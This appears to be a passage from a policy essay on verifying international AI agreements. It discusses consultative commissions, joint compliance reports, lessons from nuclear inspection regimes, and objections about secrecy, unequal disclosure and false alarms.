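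A consultative commission would give governments a place to ask about odd figures before making accusations. The commission under the first START treaty met in confidence and settled disputes. An AI commission could also keep its discussions secret but publish the date of each meeting, the rank of the delegates, and how many questions members asked and answered. Outsiders would then see if questions began to go unanswered, as Ukraine's did in February 2022.

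Regular compliance reports would complete the record. The US finding against Russia in 2023 came from one party to the dispute, so sceptics could dismiss it. A joint report would be more convincing. The Decoder describes a small precedent, in which the British and American institutes together tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3. But rivals would find it much harder to agree about their own models than two allies would about a third country's.

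None of this would prove the reports were true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which sets out six layers of verification, treats checks on compliance as essential for timely enforcement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined how well such checks had worked for nuclear weapons. The strongest systems had no known major failures, but weaker ones did. The IAEA's older system repeatedly missed secret sites because it concentrated on sites governments had declared.

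Baker still recommends starting with a limited system for AI, because each of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one. The superpowers, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range ones. A notification duty could be a starting point, if governments remembered that its early results would miss most secret activity.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are less optimistic about the nuclear comparison. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, they could measure neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement can yet establish whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Inspectors could count chips and perhaps check the size of training runs,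 but they would mostly have to trust a promise to keep a weapon "reliable" or "under human control". Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that governments could begin with confidence-building measures.

Collecting the baseline early may still be worthwhile. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a terrorist attack using AI, or a narrow escape from one, could bring rivals together quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis did. Governments could write new rules within weeks of such a shock, but they could not easily reconstruct how many chips each side had owned three years before.

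### Secrecy, concealment and false alarms

Secrecy is the most practical objection. The location of a large data centre may be sensitive, and companies fear that inspectors could steal their software. Baker answers that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, which was surely more sensitive. But Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose companies' proprietary information. AI companies have at least as much to protect, since anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole product. A first exchange would be more acceptable if it covered chips, sites and dates but left out software.

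The objection that the leader may not want a clear picture is harder to answer. A government that is far ahead may fear that its rival will work faster if it sees the size of the lead, and one that is behind may want to look closer than it is. Either could favour a vague clause because nobody could catch it breaking one. The exchange would also be unequal, since a country with seven times as much computing power has more to reveal. Rough figures, such as ranges instead of exact numbers of chips, might help, but they would also hide gradual changes. A refusal to report is ambiguous at the start, but it is a better warning sign when a government has reported for several years and then stops.

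The last objection is that alarms can do harm. If Jervis was right that pessimism about a regime can be self-fulfilling, an institute that announced that the US–Chinese channel was eroding might help to erode it. Most such announcements could well be wrong, as four in five alarms were in the earlier example of 100 regimes.

This is a reason to be careful about who raises the alarm and when, but not to stop collecting data. An institute could publish the dates and figures without declaring that an arrangement is failing. The commission could question the government concerned privately before anyone accused it publicly. But private questions also give a cheating government more time, and a few months may matter a great deal with AI. A fixed deadline would limit both risks. For example, if a government had not answered within two weeks, the commission would publish the question and report that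 it had received no reply.
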